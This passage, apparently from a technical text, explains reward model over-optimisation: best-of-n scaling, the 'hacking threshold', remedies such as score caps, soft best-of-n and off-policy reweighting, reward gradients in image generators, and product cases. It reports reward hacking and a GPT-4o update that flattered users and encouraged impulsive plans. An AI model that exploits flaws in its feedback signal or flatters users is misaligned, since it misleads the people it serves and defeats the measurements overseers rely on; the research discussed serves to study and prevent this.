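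The most heavily trained policy in that reinforcement learning experiment reached a divergence of about 250. By the formula above, best-of-n would need at least 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach the same divergence. The study's best-of-n test instead compared F with ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary. Picking summaries by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than picking them by F.

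F did well on ordinary tests. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger F scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But F was biased towards longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, F scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A bias this size hardly matters when F compares two ordinary summaries, but a policy trained to get high scores can exploit it thousands of times.

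Human labels are too expensive for tracing such curves in detail. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large "gold" feedback model stand in for people. Its labels trained smaller proxy models, and the researchers optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

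where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

The best-of-n curve rises almost in a straight line at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples to reach. The whole gain would disappear at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so measurements on small proxies can predict how larger ones will behave. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at a similar divergence.

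Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they gave no explicit law for its effect. The gold model and the proxy that copies it are also both neural networks, and they may share weaknesses that people don't have. If so, the gold score would understate the harm from over-optimizing the proxy.

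### When more samples make the answers worse

A small share of overrated answers is enough to produce such a peak. Suppose the true quality of 99% of a model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F scores these perfectly. The other 1% are worthless, but F gives each of them 1.1 because they contain something it overrates. F would still rank 98% of random pairs correctly.

| n | F's score for the chosen answer | True quality |
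|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 1.09 | 0.08 |

F's score keeps rising past the turning point, so the score alone can't be used to find it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this point the hacking threshold ("reward hacking" is the field's usual name for exploiting errors in F). According to the paper, the other possibilities as selection gets stronger are that true quality improves throughout, declines throughout, or declines at first and then improves.

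In practice, best-of-n can start to get worse at a fairly small number of samples. In a 2023 experiment cited in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), it got worse beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, which is about as often as real annotators disagree. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) found the same pattern on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning whose questions have known answers, so accuracy doesn't depend on taste. With up to 48 samples from a Llama model with eight billion weights, F's scores kept rising while accuracy fell.

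Researchers have proposed several remedies that don't change F, such as capping its scores. In the example, a cap of 0.9 makes every answer above that level tie, and the program picks among them at random. Worthless answers are then about 9% of the top group, so the true quality with 64 samples is 0.86 instead of 0.52, and it doesn't fall as n grows. A cap of 1 would change nothing, so the engineer has to know roughly where F's scores stop being reliable.

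*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a cap in a method that adds a feedback score to each candidate token as the model writes. The method worked without a cap when the scores had little influence. When they had more, the average score rose, but GPT-4, as judge, rated fewer than 40% of the answers at least as good as the comparison answers. A tight cap prevented the low ratings.

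Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score), instead of always taking the top one. Suppose three answers score 1.1, 0.95 and 0.9, and the first is worthless but the other two scores are accurate. Ordinary best-of-n picks the worthless answer, so the true quality is 0. With a β of 8, soft best-of-n picks it 67% of the time, which raises the average true quality to 0.31. When F is right, soft best-of-n lowers quality only slightly. For accurate scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, the average drops from 0.95 to 0.93. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit when a robot chose among 75 candidate actions with soft best-of-n.

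Other methods look for signs that F may be unreliable on a given answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reverses curiosity-driven exploration, in which a program seeks out the unfamiliar, by deducting points for unfamiliar answers. It needs only one F and no retraining. The 2025 evaluation of best-of-n strategies studied a related penalty for distance from the base model's usual answers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models and calibrates the weight of each, which reduced over-optimisation on mathematics and questions about images.

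*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and offers a variant of best-of-n that provably removes reward hacking, though according to the paper, the variant may be too conservative in practice. Any method that penalizes unusual answers has this problem, because the best answer to a hard question may be one that the model rarely gives.

The alternative is to correct the feedback model F. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats over-optimisation as covariate shift. F learns from the original model's answers, and because its network is of limited size, it fits those answers at the expense of others. The trained policy gives different answers, for which a different fit would be more accurate. Even unlimited labels on the original model's answers would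 not solve this.

Their method stops now and then to retrain F on the old comparisons with new weights. The weight of a comparison is

[π_now(a₁) × π_now(a₂)] / [π_old(a₁) × π_old(a₂)],

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers. If the current policy is twice as likely to give one of them and three times as likely to give the other, the comparison counts six times. On Reddit summaries and a chatbot task, this did better than standard training without a single new label. It works only while the old comparisons include answers like the new ones. If the policy has moved to answers unlike any in the data, a few comparisons get enormous weights and F learns mostly from those.

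### Sending gradients into an image generator

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which remove noise step by step, like the diffusion policies for robots. They often take a few dozen steps, using the same network for each. Because the picture is a list of continuous numbers and F is a network that takes those numbers as input, an engineer can freeze F and train the generator to minimise −F(s, picture), as Munro did with two small networks in 1987.

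The trouble is the number of steps. The weights θ affect the picture at every one of them, and each effect passes through all the later steps. Take a generator with a single number x, in which each step replaces x with 0.5x + θ. After four steps, the slope of x with respect to θ is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875.

The 1 comes from the last step and the 0.125 from the first. To compute such a sum for a real generator, backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every pass through a network with perhaps billions of weights, and storing those results soon fills a graphics processor's memory. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only a few of these results and recomputing the rest, which takes extra time. Truncation drops the terms from earlier steps. Keeping only the last step's term in the example gives a slope of 1, which has the right sign but is only a little over half the right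 size.

Two methods from 2023 made the approach practical, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning) was introduced with ImageReward, a feedback model for pictures. It stops the generator partway, predicts the finished picture in a single step, scores the prediction with F, and sends the gradient back through that step. This takes little memory, but the score is for a prediction rather than the picture the generator would have produced. DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning) runs all the steps and scores the finished picture. It limits memory use with checkpointing and by sending the gradient back through only the last few steps.

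Truncation affects the size of the gradient and also limits what training can easily change in an image. The early steps of a diffusion model largely settle the layout of a picture, and the late steps fill in detail, so a gradient that reaches only the late steps can sharpen fur much more easily than it can add a missing third fox.

### Objections to reward gradients, and the replies

Xue and colleagues raise several objections to training on reward gradients. The most basic is that F must be differentiable, and many useful scorers aren't. GenEval, a common test, uses an object detector to check whether a picture shows, for instance, three purple foxes below one blue bird. A tiny change to the picture almost never changes the result, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

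Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem because they need only the score. DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), from 2023, treats each denoising step as an action drawn from a bell curve and applies the REINFORCE update. Xue and colleagues proved that this amounts to ordinary diffusion training with an unnecessarily noisy target, which slows learning. Their own method, AWM, uses the finished picture x₀ as the target. It adds random noise ε to the picture and trains the network's output v to minimise

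A × |v − (ε − x₀)|²,

where A says how much better the picture scored than the others.

This loss is very close to the scalar loss from the driving study, f(θ − θ̂)², with A in place of the human score f. Runaway pushes should be less of a problem with AWM because it generates new images for every update, uses each batch once, and penalises divergence from a reference model.

Xue and colleagues compared AWM with Flow-GRPO, a successor of DDPO, on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. PickScore is a feedback model trained on people's choices between pictures.

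| Test | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition (GenEval) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 16.5× |
| Legible text in the picture | 0.89 in 416 GPU-hours | 0.92 in 22 GPU-hours | 19.1× |
| PickScore | 23.01 in 956 GPU-hours | 23.11 in 28 GPU-hours | 34.7× |

Some of this speed-up comes from better settings. In earlier runs that generated pictures with the same settings as Flow-GRPO, the speed-up was 8.0× on GenEval and 10.5× on PickScore, though it was 23.6× on legible text. The figures show that policy-gradient training has become much faster, but they don't show whether it beats reward gradients, because neither set of runs included ReFL or DRaFT.

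Regression can also estimate the slope from scores alone, without differentiating F. *DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) generates a group of pictures, subtracts the group's average picture and average score, and regresses the remaining score differences on the remaining picture differences. In the toy steering problem, angles of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 have scores of 0.64, 0.75 and 0.84, and the regression slope is 1.0, the true slope at −0.2. Small variations between pictures work well when F is smooth, but a yes-or-no scorer needs larger ones, because a group in which every picture fails gives no usable slope. The method reached given score levels 2.1 to 6.7 times faster than DiffusionNFT, which also trains on scores without differentiating them.

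Another objection is the amount of memory and computation required. Most generators work on a compressed version of the picture, and a large decoder network turns the result into pixels. F usually scores pixels, so the gradient has to pass back through the decoder as well. LaSRO, a method from 2025, trains a substitute for F that scores the compressed version directly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes methods that send the gradient through a shortened series of steps, and introduces one that computes F's gradient separately from training the generator. This method changes a finished picture by a limited amount in the direction that raises F's score to make a good example, and in the direction that lowers it to make a bad one. It then trains the generator on both with an ordinary loss. The decoder and F have to be in memory while the program makes the examples,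 but not while it updates the generator.

The gradient search takes even more computation when it happens during generation. In this method, called guidance, the program shifts the unfinished picture along F's slope at each step. This is the gradient-based action search from the earlier sections, applied to a picture that is still mostly noise. *VaLoP* (2026) describes a common version in which the generator guesses the finished picture and the program then passes the gradient back through F, the decoder and the generator, at every step.

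Early in the process, the guess is also misleading because it averages over many pictures that might emerge. Suppose the steering angle could still turn out to be 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average, 0.3, scores a perfect 1, but either actual outcome would score 0.96. Newer methods train a value model to predict the average final score from the noisy picture, instead of scoring the average picture. Computing the gradient then takes one backward pass through the value model.

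The remaining objection is that following F's exact gradient makes over-optimisation more likely. In image generation, *Explore or Converge?* (2026) describes the symptoms as increasingly similar outputs, repeated structures, and exaggerated small local patterns.

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) compared the two kinds of training directly, using the same score, starting weights and computing budget for both. Each trained a fast image generator to match a slow one. On small pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the fast generator took 8 steps instead of 256. On COCO, a collection of captioned pictures, it took 5 instead of 50. The score measured how closely the fast generator's picture resembled the slow generator's, according to either one frozen image network or four. The results are in FID, which measures how far generated pictures differ from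 real ones as a group, so lower is better. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation between training runs.

| Pictures and score | Policy gradient | Reward gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 |
| ImageNet, four networks | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, one network | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 |
| COCO, four networks | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 |

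The policy gradient did better each time, clearly on COCO and less clearly on ImageNet, where the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Silver and colleagues had found that following the slope has its greatest advantage when actions have many dimensions, as pictures do. The results may differ because their test used a smooth cost with an exact derivative through the policy. Here the gradient passed back through only some of the steps, to fit in 80 gigabytes of memory, and F was a network whose slopes may be poor.

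Tighkhorshid and colleagues argue that random sampling smooths out F's errors, and the rippled steering curve shows how this can happen. At −0.2 the exact slope had the wrong sign, but a policy that samples angles with a standard deviation of 0.1 averages over several ripples, so its average update almost exactly matches the true slope. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of truncation. The reward-gradient runs also left out the random noise that the policy-gradient runs added at each step. The score measured resemblance to another generator's picture, so the results provide little evidence about feedback models that learned from people.

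Sampling did not prevent over-optimisation either. The score kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving, and longer training produced visible artefacts. Tighkhorshid and colleagues decided when to stop by measuring FID on separate pictures instead of using the score. Using four networks instead of one reduced the problem but did not solve it. It helped because an exploit has to work on all four.

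### Why words block the gradient

None of the gradient methods applies directly to text, because F can't be differentiated with respect to a choice between tokens. If a small change in the weights raises the probability of "good" from 0.40 to 0.41, the chosen token usually stays the same, so F's score does too.

When the list of actions is short, a program can compute the probability-weighted average of the scores exactly. It can't do this for generated text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ different 100-token answers. Language models usually learn from a feedback model through policy-gradient training, which estimates the average from samples.

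The alternative is to relax the choice by giving F a blend of the options. For text, this is a blend of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network. But the blend may not represent what the model would write. Suppose the embeddings of "left", "straight" and "right" are −1, 0 and 1, and F gives "straight" a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0. A model that chooses "left" half the time and "right" the other half produces a blend of 0, which is the embedding of "straight". F gives the blend a perfect score, although every answer the model could write scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, so a blend will seldom match another word exactly and is more likely to match nothing in F's training data.

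The Gumbel-softmax method, from 2016, reduces the problem by adding random noise to the model's token scores and sharpening the result until the blend is close to a single token. The gradient becomes more erratic as the blend gets sharper. The straight-through method gives F the real token but computes the gradient as if F had received the blend. F then scores real text, but the gradient comes from a slightly different calculation and can point the wrong way. Both methods also need F and the language model to divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise the blend is meaningless as input to F. As with diffusion, each step depends on the ones before it, so a full gradient has to pass back through hundreds of steps.

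The 2026 work on MMLU-Pro uses F's gradient to refine answers at run time without changing the language model's weights. Over one to eight refinement steps, F's score rose moderately and then levelled off. As computing time increased for both methods, accuracy held up better with refinement than with best-of-n. The small number of steps may act as a limit, much as a small n does. The experiment compared the method with ranking, not with policy-gradient training, so it does not show that F's gradient could replace the usual way of training language models.

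### Predicted user reactions in products

In 2025, two companies described what happened when they trained chatbots on feedback that users gave by pressing a button. Unlike paid labelers, who follow instructions, users give this feedback only when they choose to. Both companies used it as a reward in reinforcement learning, rather than as a differentiable loss or a way to rank answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that users' ratings can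 favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Besides using the ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI did not describe a feedback model, but it must have had some way of turning past ratings into a reward for new answers, which nobody had rated, and a learned predictor is the obvious candidate. The case is good evidence that a reward from user ratings can contribute to flattery in a real product. It can't show how much of the effect came from errors in a predictor, because even a perfect predictor of the ratings would reward flattery if users like it.

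In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a network to predict whether a user would give an answer a "love" reaction. They used its prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests against the existing chatbot, love reactions from real users rose by as much as 28%. The researchers also reported reward hacking and had to balance the new reward against the others.

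The 28% measures the reaction that the network learned to predict. It confirms that the training raised the score people actually gave, which most of the experiments with stand-in judges cannot show. It does not establish that the answers were more useful, because a chatbot can also get more hearts by being affectionate.
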